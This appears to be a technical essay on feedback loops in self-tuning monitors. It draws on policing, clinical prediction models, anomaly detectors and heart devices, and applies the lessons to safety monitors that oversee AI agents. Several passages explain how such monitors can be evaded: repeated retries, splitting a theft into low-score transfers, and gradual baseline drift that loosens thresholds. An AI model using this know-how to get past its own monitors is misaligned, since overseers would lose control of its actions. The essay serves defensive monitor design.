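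Semsar and colleagues then simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever simple statistics show the most crime. Hot spots policing had similar feedback problems. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, and in some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighborhoods. The feedback loop therefore doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm, and engineers who retuned a monitor by hand from its own log could create the same loop.

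### Agents and users who adapt

Verdicts also change what people and agents submit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that traffic forecasts can defeat themselves when drivers crowd onto the recommended route. Video recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because people click on whatever the system ranks highly.

Even simple retries can make a monitor's log misleading. Suppose a monitor blocks each unsafe attempt with a probability of 80%, and 100 attackers each try up to five times, stopping when they succeed. On average, they make 336 attempts, and the monitor blocks 269. Its recall per action is still 80%, but about 67 of the 100 attackers get through. Attackers who learned from each block would succeed more often.

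If a monitor keeps blocking a team's harmless database commands, the team may give up and move that work to another tool. False blocks and complaints then fall, even though the monitor is no more accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a group can shrink this way with each round of training until it disappears from the data.

*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of adaptive tutoring to show how a system can hold someone back while meeting its own target. The tutor picks questions that a student should get right at a fixed rate, such as 50%. Students learn only from questions close to their level and slowly forget otherwise. The grader wrongly rejects some correct answers from students who write non-standard English. This lowers their graded success rate, so the tutor gives them easier questions until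 the rate returns to the target.

If the grader makes few such errors, these students get easier questions but still learn. Above a critical error rate, the questions are too easy to teach them anything, and their ability declines. The critical rate is

ε* = 1 − p*/s

where p* is the target success rate and s is the true success rate on the easiest questions that a student can still learn from. The model's default settings correspond to p* = 50% and s = 52.1%, so the critical rate is only about 4%. The graded success rate stays at 50% on both sides of it, so the tutor's main statistic gives no sign that a student is trapped.

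The sharp cutoff comes from a simplified version of the model. In the full simulation, learning fades gradually as questions get too easy, and students graded with a 5% error rate still improved from an average ability of 0.5 to 0.884, compared with 0.922 for students graded without errors. With a 15% error rate, the gap grew from 0.038 to 0.147. There is also little evidence on how often real graders make this mistake. Kamalov and colleagues tested three small language models on 40 correct answers rewritten in non-standard English. One model rejected two answers, and the others rejected none.

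Choosing 10% of the questions at random reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.035, because the tutor still relied on the biased grades. A better method cut the gap to 0.003. It gave a slightly harder question to students who had stayed behind the rest of the class for several steps, and it never lowered its estimate of a student's level below what the student had demonstrated on such a question.

A monitor could trap an agent in the same way if the agent had to earn wider permissions through approved actions. If the monitor often blocked its legitimate actions, the agent might stick to trivial tasks, which would raise its approval rate but never show that it could handle more.

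### Alarms that prevent their own confirmation

Some monitors warn a user or steer an agent toward a safer action instead of blocking. The log then contains an outcome, but the monitor's intervention has changed it. Hospitals have long had this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that treatment after an alert can prevent the event that would have shown the alert was right.

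Suppose 40% of a group of patients would die without extra care and 20% would die with it, and a hospital gives extra care when the predicted risk is above 30%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so the patients get extra care and 20% die. Engineers train a second model on those results, and it predicts 20%, so the hospital withdraws the extra care and 40% die. The third model predicts 40% again. Each model fits the latest data perfectly, but every second one leads the hospital to withdraw care that would have saved lives.

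Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will seem to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, showed mathematically that a model's actual performance can worsen with updates even when the fitting method improves.

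A false alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) considered a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death, which leads doctors to give only comfort care, so the patient dies. They simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays, in which about 10% of patients died. At first, the model wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who would have survived. If doctors always followed the model, each of these false alarms became a recorded death in the data for its next update.

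Among 1,000 patients, that would turn 100 deaths into 280 in the records. After each update, the simulation reset the alert threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 20%. But the records no longer counted the earlier false alarms as false. If a hospital used only the new data, and the model kept ranking patients in the same order, the reset would flag another fifth of the remaining survivors. The true false positive rate would be 36% after one update and 49% after two, while the records would show 20% each time.

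Adam and colleagues also kept the original training data, which slowed the increase, but the true rate still climbed. With a logistic regression model, the AUROC stayed about the same throughout, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold. An operator who tracked a monitor's AUROC could miss threshold drift for the same reason. Keeping the threshold fixed while retraining the model made the problem worse, so freezing one part of a configuration isn't necessarily safe if the scores can still change.

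The damage was smaller when the simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model. When the new training data left out every patient the model had flagged, the results were almost as good as those from a method given the exact set of wrong labels. Adam and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case, since real doctors rarely follow a model every time.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect of alerts that save lives, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods. After each period, they retrained a model that predicts death, with a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest scenario, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the share of survivors the model correctly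 left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%.

That is a surprisingly large drop for so few changed outcomes, and treatment may not have caused all of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk would die of neglect. With 1,000 patients and 10% mortality, this adds about four deaths, while treatment prevents four or five. Deaths among low-risk patients are especially damaging because the threshold must fall a long way to flag such patients. This might explain why more effective treatment made fairly little difference. Averaged over all the retrainings, the share of survivors left unflagged was 60% with no intervention, 48% when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and 41% when they prevented half.

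The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors left unflagged, after one retraining. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using one that predicted kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths. Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients were treated because of an alert, or removing those patients from the data. Neither fully restored performance, and the published study found no updating method that always worked.

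A monitor's log could mislead the outer loop that tunes its thresholds in two ways. If the outer loop counts every block as a confirmed threat, it treats false alarms as evidence that the monitor was right, as in Adam and colleagues' simulation. If it counts every warning without a later incident as a false alarm, it will treat warnings that prevented incidents as mistakes and make the monitor more lenient.

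### When retraining settles down

Some of these loops are stable. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models that change the data they later learn from, and gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable point. At a stable point, the model is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining no longer changes it. For suitable measures of error, retraining converges if

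ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the error increases as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects that fit. In words, the model's influence on the data must be weak enough that each retraining changes the model less than the one before.

The guarantee requires weak influence and assumptions about the shape of the error function, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it fails if any of these conditions does not hold. A hard threshold can violate the condition on influence. In the hospital example, lowering the predicted risk from just above 30% to just below it doubles the death rate, and retraining alternates between two models forever.

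Even when retraining converges, the result can be wrong. Suppose 2% of a monitor's approved actions are unsafe, and reviewers find all of them. But a higher estimate of the unsafe share from the monitor makes the reviewers more suspicious, and they wrongly report an extra half a percentage point for every point in the estimate. Starting from zero, the estimate rises to 2%, 3%, 3.5% and so on, settling at 4%, twice the true figure. If the extra were 0.9 points, the estimate would settle at 20%, and if it were one point or more, the estimate would never settle.

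Hardt shows that in simple cases like this, two updates are enough to measure the feedback. The estimate rose by 2 points and then by 1, so the feedback strength is 1/2. Subtracting half of the 2% estimate from the 3% estimate gives the true share, 2%. This works only if the true share and the reviewers' habits stay the same between updates.

Hardt also proves that retraining can converge however strongly a model reinforces itself, if each update shrinks the result enough. But the amount of shrinkage affects the estimate it settles on. If reviewers added 1.5 points for every point in the estimate, halving each new estimate would make it settle at 4%, and dividing it by four would make it settle at 0.8%. When the feedback is equally strong for every kind of case, shrinking preserves the relative sizes of the estimates, so a monitor could still rank the cases correctly, but a threshold depends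 on the estimates' actual values.

Hardt's result also requires the data to contain what he calls a stable signal, some part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. In the example, this is the 2% of actions that reviewers correctly report. Without it, the estimate would halve each time and shrink toward zero, however many actions were unsafe. An outer loop that reads only verdicts has no such signal.

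A monitor can also be stable without being safe. Suppose attackers learn to split a theft into small transfers that each get a low risk score. The monitor approves them, nobody notices the losses, and retraining on the log of those approvals changes nothing. A monitor that blocks everything can be just as stable, because no action runs and so no outcome can show that a block was mistaken.

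## How adaptive anomaly detectors limit what they learn from

An anomaly detector compares new data with a baseline, its record of what is normal, and flags whatever differs too much. But normal behavior changes over time. For example, a website adds pages, a machine wears, or a company starts running jobs at night. If the baseline is fixed, the detector will eventually flag much of this normal change. If the detector instead updates its baseline from the cases it accepted, any attack or fault it missed becomes part of its definition of normal.

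Contamination occurs when anomalies enter the baseline, making the detector more likely to miss similar ones. Learning only from cases that look completely ordinary removes the anomalies, but it also removes unusual benign cases, so the baseline becomes too narrow and false alarms increase.

### What a little contamination does

*When Normality Shifts* (Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of synthetic speech that learns only from genuine recordings. One method resets the threshold to the 99th percentile of the scores in an unlabelled stream, which should give about 1% false alarms if nearly all the speech is genuine. The detector caught 70.7% of the fakes in a separate test when the stream contained no fakes, but only 17.2% when 5% of the stream was fake. This is mainly because the threshold always flags 1% of the stream, which can include at most a fifth of the fakes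 in it.

A second method was more robust:

threshold = median + z × 1.4826 × MAD

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their median, and z is a constant calculated from recordings known to be genuine. A few extreme scores barely move a median, so this method still caught 62.3% of fakes at the same level of contamination. It failed when fakes made up 25% or more of the stream. The method needs no labels from the stream, but it works only when anomalies are a small minority.

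*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured both faults. Its detector flags a new case if it looks more extreme than nearly all of a reference set, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows averages over six image datasets when outliers made up 5% of the reference set.

| Reference set | False alarms | Outliers caught, relative to first row |
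|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the outliers | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Most suspicious 5% deleted | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 most suspicious cases checked, confirmed outliers deleted | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Perfectly clean | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Contamination halved the number of outliers caught. Deleting every suspicious case let the detector catch far more, but only by raising false alarms to more than three times the target. Using fifty outside labels recovered most of the lost detections without that increase in false alarms.

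The detector's performance depended on which 50 cases were labelled. When Bashari and colleagues labelled 50 random cases and used only the honest ones as the reference set, the detector caught nothing. Even a new case more extreme than all 50 would only rank first out of 51, which happens by chance about 2% of the time, so it could never meet a 1% limit.

### Leaving out flagged points

*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) presents SPOT, an algorithm that sets its own threshold and keeps adjusting it. The mathematics comes from flood protection. After a North Sea storm killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, statisticians had to work out how high the dikes should be, which meant estimating the chance of waves higher than any on record. Extreme value theory makes such estimates possible because the highest values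 of most distributions thin out in one of a few standard shapes.

The user of SPOT chooses q, the acceptable probability that a normal value exceeds the threshold. SPOT takes about 1,000 unlabelled values and marks a preliminary level t, usually their 98th percentile. It then fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which the highest values exceed t. The curve has a scale σ and a shape γ, and the threshold is

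threshold = t + (σ/γ) × ((q × n/N)^(−γ) − 1)

where n is the number of values so far and N is the number above t.

Suppose the values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q is 0.001. For the first 1,000 values, t is about 2.05, and 20 values exceed it. A typical fit would be σ = 0.40 and γ = −0.1. Then q × n/N is 0.05, and the threshold is 2.05 + (0.40/−0.1) × (0.05^0.1 − 1) = 3.09, which matches the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds under the true distribution.

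SPOT flags any later value above the threshold, such as 3.5, and leaves it out of all further calculations. It adds a value to the high values, refits the curve and recalculates the threshold only if the value lies between t and the threshold, as 2.5 does. A value below t, such as 1, only increases n.

Some flagged values are normal, so excluding them could start the percentile ratchet, in which the threshold tightens round after round. This caused no serious trouble in 100 simulated runs of 15,000 values each, and the average error in the threshold shrank as data accumulated. One likely reason is that SPOT discards only about one normal value in 1,000 and keeps all the earlier high ones.

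Siffer and colleagues also tested SPOT on real network traffic, looking for scans that send many requests to open connections. With q set to one in 10,000, it caught 86% of the malicious traffic with a false positive rate below 4%. SPOT scored 50-millisecond windows, and an alert flagged every connection in the window. Both rates are per connection, so the false positive rate isn't directly comparable with q.

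Instead of using ground truth, SPOT assumes that anomalies are rare and extreme, even among the first 1,000 values, which nobody checks. If ten of those values came from an attack, a threshold that only one value in 1,000 should exceed would probably be higher than most of the ten, and SPOT would accept similar attacks later. Like DreamGuard's false-alert budget, q limits false alerts but not missed attacks.

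SPOT assumes that the distribution of normal values stays the same. DSPOT, a variant for changing data, subtracts the average of the last d unflagged values from each new value and applies SPOT to the differences. On the day of an explosion at a French nuclear plant in 2017, DSPOT followed the ordinary movements of the operator's share price and flagged the fall at about the time of the announcement.

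DSPOT never discards old peaks, so its thresholds can become outdated. In satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the peaks mostly pointed upward for the first 8,000 minutes and downward afterward, and the earlier peaks kept the upper threshold too high. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

DSPOT leaves the values it flags out of its average, so it can fail to adapt when normal behavior changes. Suppose normal values average 10, DSPOT flags anything more than 3 above the average, and a legitimate change moves normal values to 15. DSPOT flags every new value, so the average stays at 10 and the alarms continue until someone confirms that the new level is normal.

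### Voting by time slices

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) describes a different way to clean the training data of a network intrusion sensor. The system divided 300 hours of traffic from two web servers at a university computer science department into slices, ending each slice when the flow of new content leveled off, and trained a small model on each. The slices averaged about 2 hours and 20 minutes, so an attack that lasts an hour or two can affect only the models trained on that period.

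The models then vote on whether each packet of data is abnormal, with more weight for models trained on more packets. The final model learns from a packet only if the weighted share of "abnormal" votes is at most a cutoff, V. The system automatically searches for a low V that still accepts most of the packets on which the models disagree. The resulting cutoff was 0.35 for one server and 0.02 for the other.

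| Training data | Attacks caught, first server | False alarms, first server | Attacks caught, second server | False alarms, second server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 0% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Cleaned automatically | 92.9% | 0.16% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Cleaned with hand-tuned settings | 100% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.10% |

The models trained on uncleaned traffic caught no attacks, presumably because that traffic contained the same attacks. The results cover only one class of attack, on web forum software. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues say that determining the ground truth for an entire realistic dataset is infeasible, so the sensor's performance on other attacks is unknown.

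Voting among models can't correct a weakness they all share. Every model used the same detection algorithm, which treated binary media files as anomalous. In a few periods, these files pushed the alert rate as high as 30%. The recommended solution was to send media files to a different detector.

To follow changes in traffic, the system keeps the 25 newest slice models, which cover about 75 hours, and retrains the final model whenever a new slice model replaces the oldest. A new kind of legitimate traffic has to appear in enough slices before the final model accepts it. If all slices count equally, 17 of the 25 slice models must accept the traffic when V stays at 0.35, which takes about 51 hours, and all 25 must accept it when V stays at 0.02, which takes about 75 hours.

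An attack that lasts that long enters the training data in the same way. The method assumes that attacks are brief and unevenly spread in time, and Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a long-lasting attack from a legitimate change. If low-level malicious traffic is present all week, every slice includes it and the models all classify it as normal.

Updating made little difference while the traffic was stable. On the first server, it raised detection from 94.7% to 98.4% with almost the same rate of false alarms. On the second, where detection was already 100%, it doubled false alarms from 0.13% to 0.26%. It made a bigger difference on traffic collected months later. The original model raised alerts on about 7% of that traffic, while the updating model's alert rate fell back below 1%. The detection rates come only from the earlier traffic, so the lower alert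 rate doesn't show that the updated model still caught attacks.

### Fixed reference periods

Factories have long avoided contamination by keeping the data they learn from separate from the data they judge. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, tracks a measurement such as the diameter of a part. Engineers first collect samples during a reference period when they have established that the process is working properly. They calculate the mean and standard deviation, draw limits three standard errors above and below the mean, and then keep those limits fixed. If the estimates are accurate, about one in 370 samples from a healthy process falls outside the limits.

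The reference period contains ground truth because somebody has checked it, but it also has to be long. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) simulated 100,000 charts for each of many scenarios. With five reference samples of five measurements each, the average false alarm rate was 1.17%, and a tenth of the charts had rates of about 3% or more. With 200 samples, the average was 0.29%.

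Engineers with a short reference period therefore have good reason to keep updating the limits. Huberts and colleagues started charts with five samples and updated them over the next 1,995. The process sometimes went wrong during that time and stayed wrong until the chart raised an alarm. In some scenarios, the operator could not tell why an alarm had sounded, so the chart learned from every sample that hadn't triggered one. In others, the operator found the cause, kept samples that had triggered false alarms, and removed every sample taken since the fault began.

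The table shows the average number of samples between false alarms after updating, where about 370 is ideal. A Shewhart chart tests each sample separately, while an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tests a running average and is better at detecting small, lasting shifts.

| Chart and type of fault | Cause of alarms unknown | Cause of alarms known |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, small and rare | 143 | 369 |
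| Shewhart, large and frequent | 371 | 370 |
| EWMA, small and rare | 155 | 343 |
| EWMA, large and frequent | 23 | 342 |

The damage depends on which faults a chart misses. The Shewhart chart caught 99.99% of the samples with large faults, so almost none entered its baseline. It caught only about 1% of the samples with small faults and added the rest to its baseline. The EWMA chart caught 70% of the samples with large faults because its running average takes time to respond, and the samples it missed shifted its estimate of the mean so much that healthy samples looked abnormal. When the operator knew the cause of each alarm, the EWMA chart caught 82% of them and its baseline stayed accurate.

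Contamination can therefore make a detector either too lenient or too strict. It raised the speech detector's threshold, which made that detector more lenient, but it moved the center of the EWMA chart's baseline, which caused more false alarms.

A fixed reference fails when honest data change. In Niekurzak and colleagues' experiment, a frozen threshold intended to give 1% false alarms gave 20.2% on a newer collection of speech with different sources and compression. Resetting the threshold on the new stream didn't solve the problem, because the scores now separated real speech from fakes less well. The equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) rose from 8.5% to 22.1%. At a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, the detector caught almost no fakes.

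### Whether to update at all

Detectors that stop learning after their initial training have done surprisingly well in recent tests. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 detectors that update themselves with 19 other methods on time series from 17 real datasets. When the other methods ran on streaming data, they trained on an initial batch and then stayed fixed. These frozen methods were significantly more accurate in most settings. Their lead narrowed on series selected for drift, but the updating methods still didn't overtake them.

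The frozen methods may have outperformed the updating ones because they are better at modeling sequences, rather than because updating is harmful. Most of the updating methods came from research that treats each data point separately, while many real anomalies are unusual sequences of individually ordinary points. An operator choosing a detector should still ask for evidence that updating improves on a frozen version of the same detector.

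A compromise is to keep the baseline frozen until a drift detector, a program that watches for changes in a data stream, raises an alarm. Many drift detectors track a classifier's error rate, so they need true labels soon after each prediction. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested 10 of these detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally performed worst on gradual change. In one set of trials on an artificial stream, three common detectors missed 20% to 80% of gradual changes, depending on the detector and the classifier. Adaptive baselines also absorb gradual change more easily than any other kind.

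Some drift detectors don't need labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses control-chart methods and reports detecting drift better than earlier methods when computing power is limited. Alarms from these detectors still don't show whether a change is legitimate.

Testing such tools is difficult because nobody usually knows when real data started to drift, so *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds artificial drift to seven real data streams. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) covers 396 runs with contaminated training data, but sets every threshold using clean, labelled data. This benchmark design isolates the damage to the models but leaves out the part of the problem that matters most for self-tuning, because a self-tuning monitor would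 have to set its threshold from contaminated data too.

### Limiting how fast the baseline moves

Anyone whose behavior feeds an adaptive baseline can deliberately shift it by gradually changing that behavior. One defense is to limit how far the baseline may move in a given time. For example, an operator might let a monitor's threshold of 0.60 rise by at most 0.01 a week. But after 11 weeks the threshold could reach 0.71, and the monitor would then approve the earlier branch deletion, which scored 0.70. So the operator also needs to limit total movement, for instance to 0.05 from the last threshold that people tested on labelled cases.

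These limits also slow down legitimate adjustments. If a model upgrade raised every risk score by 0.10, the weekly limit alone would stretch the threshold's adjustment over ten weeks, and the total limit would stop it halfway. A person would then have to check that the scores had shifted for a harmless reason before approving the rest of the change.

Another defense is to delay each update until there is evidence that recent data are normal. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, studied a rule of this kind that Capizzi and Masarotto had proposed in 2020. For each new measurement, the rule calculates the distance from the current mean in standard deviations and squares it. It allows an update once

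sum of squared distances < A × d − B

where d is the number of measurements since the last update. Capizzi and Masarotto suggested A = 1.5 and B = 50.

If the process is healthy and the baseline is accurate, the squared distances average 1. The left side then grows by 1 per measurement and the right side by 1.5, so the first update comes after about 100 measurements. If the process has shifted by one standard deviation, the squared distances average 2 and the left side stays larger, so the rule doesn't permit an update. But if the shift is half a standard deviation, the squared distances average only 1.25, and the rule permits an update after about 200 measurements. A typical Shewhart chart takes about 202 measurements to detect a shift that small. In simulations, more than 60% of charts updated their limits with data from the faulty process before they raised an alarm.

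Even so, updating helped on balance when there were only 50 reference measurements, because the original limits were so imprecise that even slightly contaminated data improved them. With 500 or more, updating often made the charts worse, and Huberts and colleagues advise engineers to consider whether they still need to update. In data on the tightening of truck engine bolts, with 102 reference measurements, the suggested settings allowed no updates. Settings chosen for the size of the reference set allowed several, and the chart detected a fault more than two batches sooner, with 17 measurements in each batch.

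Operators sometimes want the baseline to move steadily in one direction. Dynatrace, a software monitoring company, has a quality gate that checks new software releases against limits on measures such as response time. It can set these limits from its first five checks and then adjust them using every later result. If an improvement cuts a service's response time from 200 to 175 milliseconds, the limit tightens, and a later release that takes 200 milliseconds triggers a warning or fails.

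This ratchet is useful because the gate measures the outcome directly and a faster response is better. For a monitor's block rate, neither higher nor lower is better in itself. If the gate's limits also loosened to follow gradual slowdowns, a service could return to 200 milliseconds over many releases without failing a check. To prevent this, an operator could let the limits tighten automatically but require a person's approval to loosen them.

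## How heart devices and hospital alarms adjust their own thresholds

Heart devices have adjusted thresholds from their own verdicts for decades, often with good results. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), each heartbeat produces a sharp spike called a QRS complex. A detector has to distinguish these spikes from muscle noise, electrode movement and the heart's smaller waves. Spike height differs between patients and can change within minutes, so a fixed threshold often fails. Kristof, Kapsecker and colleagues (2024), in *QRS detection in single-lead, telehealth electrocardiogram signals*, tested 18 detectors, one of which required spikes to reach a fixed minimum height. On some groups of recordings people made at home, that detector returned no result at least 99% of the time.

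### Sorting beats from noise

The most widely used adaptive detector comes from Pan and Tompkins (1985), in *A Real-Time QRS Detection Algorithm*. It filters the ECG, squares the slope of the signal and averages the result over 150 milliseconds, which leaves a series of peaks. It also keeps two running levels, S for the height of recent beats and N for the height of recent noise. If a peak is above the threshold, the detector counts it as a beat and updates S. Otherwise it counts the peak as noise and updates N:

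new S = 0.125 × peak + 0.875 × S

new N = 0.125 × peak + 0.875 × N

threshold = N + 0.25 × (S − N)

The detector gets no feedback on whether it sorted a peak correctly, so one wrong verdict can lead to others. Suppose S is 1 and N is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.325. An electrode then moves during a beat and produces a peak of height 8. The detector accepts the peak, which raises S to 1.875 and the threshold to about 0.54.

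Beats with a height of 0.5 would have passed before the disturbance, but the detector now counts them as noise. The first one after the disturbance raises N to 0.15 and the threshold to 0.58, and the second raises the threshold to 0.61. If such beats continued without a correction, N would approach 0.5 and the threshold 0.84. S would stay at 1.875 because it changes only when the detector finds a beat.

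### Searching for the missing beat

Pan and Tompkins included a correction called search-back in their detector. The detector keeps an average of recent intervals between beats, and if 166% of that average passes without a beat, it goes back over the peaks it rejected. It accepts the highest one if it is above half the threshold.

In the example, the detector would search after missing one beat. The search uses half the threshold, 0.29, so the beat of height 0.5 now counts. A peak found this way gets twice the usual weight, so S becomes 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.875, or 1.53. The threshold falls to 0.495, just low enough for the next beat to pass normally.

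Search-back works because it uses a fact about hearts that doesn't depend on the detector's verdicts. A heart that has been beating steadily will probably beat again soon, so a long gap suggests that the detector missed a beat. The detector uses similar facts to avoid counting false beats. It ignores anything within 200 milliseconds of a beat, because the heart can't beat again that quickly. If a peak arrives within 360 milliseconds of a beat and is less than half as steep, the detector treats it as a T wave, which the heart produces as it recovers from a beat.

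The detector in a heart device senses about 100,000 beats a day at fairly regular intervals, while a safety monitor may encounter very few unsafe actions, at unpredictable times. An operator could give the monitor regular events to detect by planting a known unsafe test action every few hours.

Search-back works poorly when the heartbeat is irregular, because the detector can't predict when the next beat is due. Pan and Tompkins therefore halve the thresholds for irregular rhythms, so the detector catches more beats but also mistakes more noise for beats.

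A large enough disturbance can make search-back fail even when the rhythm is regular. Because the detector squares the slope, a spike ten times as steep as a normal beat produces a peak about 100 times as high. If normal beats have a height of 1, that single peak raises S to 13.4 and the threshold to 3.4. The detector then misses every normal beat, and search-back misses them too, because even half the threshold, 1.7, is above 1.

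*Pan-Tompkins++* (Imtiaz and Khan, 2022) shows this in a ten-minute recording. After an exceptionally high peak, the detector found no beats from 41 to 385 seconds. It then detected another very high peak and found nothing from 387 seconds to the end. In total, it found no beats for about 93% of the recording.

Their revised detector adds a less strict search. If it detects no beat for 1.4 seconds, it accepts the highest recent peak above 20% of the lower threshold. That peak then makes up 75% of the new S, so two such corrections would bring S from 13.4 down to 1.8.

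The forgiving search is risky in patients whose hearts beat slowly or pause, because a long gap may not mean that the device missed a beat. A heart beating 40 times a minute has 1.5 seconds between beats, so the search would start before every beat and might accept noise as a beat. It could also hide a real pause by finding a beat that never happened.

### How accurate these detectors are

Pan and Tompkins tested their detector on 48 half-hour recordings in which two cardiologists had agreed on every beat. The detector missed 277 of about 116,000 beats and reported 507 false ones, a total error rate of about 0.7%.

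The error rate varied widely between patients. Three recordings produced 367 of the 507 false beats. In one of them, the patient had unusually tall P waves (small waves that normally come just before the QRS complex), and the errors were 12.5% of the beats. An operator who looked only at a monitor's overall error rate could similarly miss a group of users for whom the monitor worked badly.

When Imtiaz and Khan ran the original detector on the same database, false beats and missed beats were each about 0.8%. Their revision reduced these to 0.4% and 0.5%. Both detectors did far worse on a noisier collection, with 25.0% false beats and 19.7% missed beats for the original, and 19.0% and 17.6% for the revision.

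Kristof and colleagues found a similar gap with newer detectors. On recordings made under clinical supervision, 12 of the 18 detectors had an F1 score of at least 0.96. On poor-quality recordings made at home, none scored above 0.84. The best two detectors still did well on good-quality home recordings, so the main problem was noise rather than the home setting.

Even the standard scores may be too generous. Porr and Macfarlane (2024) argue in *A new QRS detector stress test combining temporal jitter and F-score (JF)* that most tests use clean recordings and count a beat as correct even if the detector gets its timing slightly wrong. They recorded 25 people sitting, walking, jogging and doing other tasks, and devised a score that also penalizes timing errors. Popular detectors scored between 50% and 100%, depending on the detector and the noise. With loose cables, 19 of the 125 recordings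 were too noisy for a person to mark the beats, so the score leaves out some of the hardest cases.

### Defibrillators that set a new threshold after every beat

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has to detect both ordinary heartbeats and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. If it detects fibrillation, it delivers a shock. Fibrillation signals are often small and vary widely in height, so a threshold that suits normal beats may be too high to detect them.

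Many ICDs solve this by changing the threshold within each beat. *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* (Lee, Salazar and Tseng, 2021) describes the method in devices from Medtronic and Boston Scientific. After each beat, the threshold starts at 75% of that beat's height, which keeps the device from counting the T wave as another beat. It then decays toward a minimum, called the sensitivity, that doctors program. A lower minimum makes the device more sensitive.

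Medtronic caps the starting threshold at eight times the programmed sensitivity, while Boston Scientific does not cap it. With a sensitivity of 0.3 millivolts (mV), the cap is 2.4 mV. After a beat of 12 mV, an uncapped threshold would start at 9 mV. A fibrillation signal of 3 mV would exceed the capped threshold immediately, but would not exceed the uncapped threshold until that threshold had decayed by two thirds. The cap therefore limits how much one large signal can affect later verdicts.

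Lee and colleagues describe a 52-year-old woman whose Boston Scientific device needed replacing. Her heartbeat signals had looked adequate in the clinic but measured less than 5 mV during the operation. Her doctors deliberately caused fibrillation four times to find out whether the new device would work.

| Device | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific | 1.5 mV | Missed the fibrillation completely |
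| Boston Scientific | 1.0 mV | Delayed detection, then an unsuccessful shock |
| Medtronic | 1.2 mV | Missed some signals but detected the fibrillation |
| Medtronic | 0.3 mV | Detected the fibrillation satisfactorily |

After each Boston Scientific test, the doctors had to rescue her with an external shock. During the first, the device had tried to pace her heart, as it would for a slow heartbeat. Its own record of beats would have indicated the wrong problem. The manufacturer later examined the device and reported that it was working as designed.

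The cap probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At a sensitivity setting of 1.2 mV, the cap was 9.6 mV, so it would have had no effect after a 5 mV beat, 75% of which is 3.75 mV. It could have had an effect at 0.3 mV, where it was 2.4 mV. Sensitivity settings alone don't explain the difference either, because the Boston Scientific device did worse at 1.0 mV than the Medtronic device did at 1.2 mV. The two makers also filter signals differently. With one patient and no tests at matching settings, it's impossible to separate these causes.

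Implanted heart monitors, which record rhythms but don't deliver shocks, provide more direct evidence for capping the threshold. *Programming Optimization in Implantable Cardiac Monitors to Reduce False-Positive Arrhythmia Alerts* (Guarracini, Testolina and colleagues, 2022) describes eight patients whose monitors sent many false alerts. In two of them, a large extra beat would raise the threshold so far that the monitor missed the next normal beat and reported a slow heart rate. Doctors limited the starting threshold to about 0.47 mV, and over the next month these false alerts fell from 11 to 0 in one patient and from 60 to 6 in the other.

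Four other patients had extra beats that were too small for the monitor to detect. Making the threshold decay faster cut their false slow-heart alerts from 327 to 0, but one patient's false alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, rose from 12 to 29. Guarracini and colleagues had good evidence about false alerts because a technician reviewed every alert, but the patients didn't wear a separate ECG recorder, so nobody knows whether the new settings missed any real rhythm problems.

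### Checking a second signal

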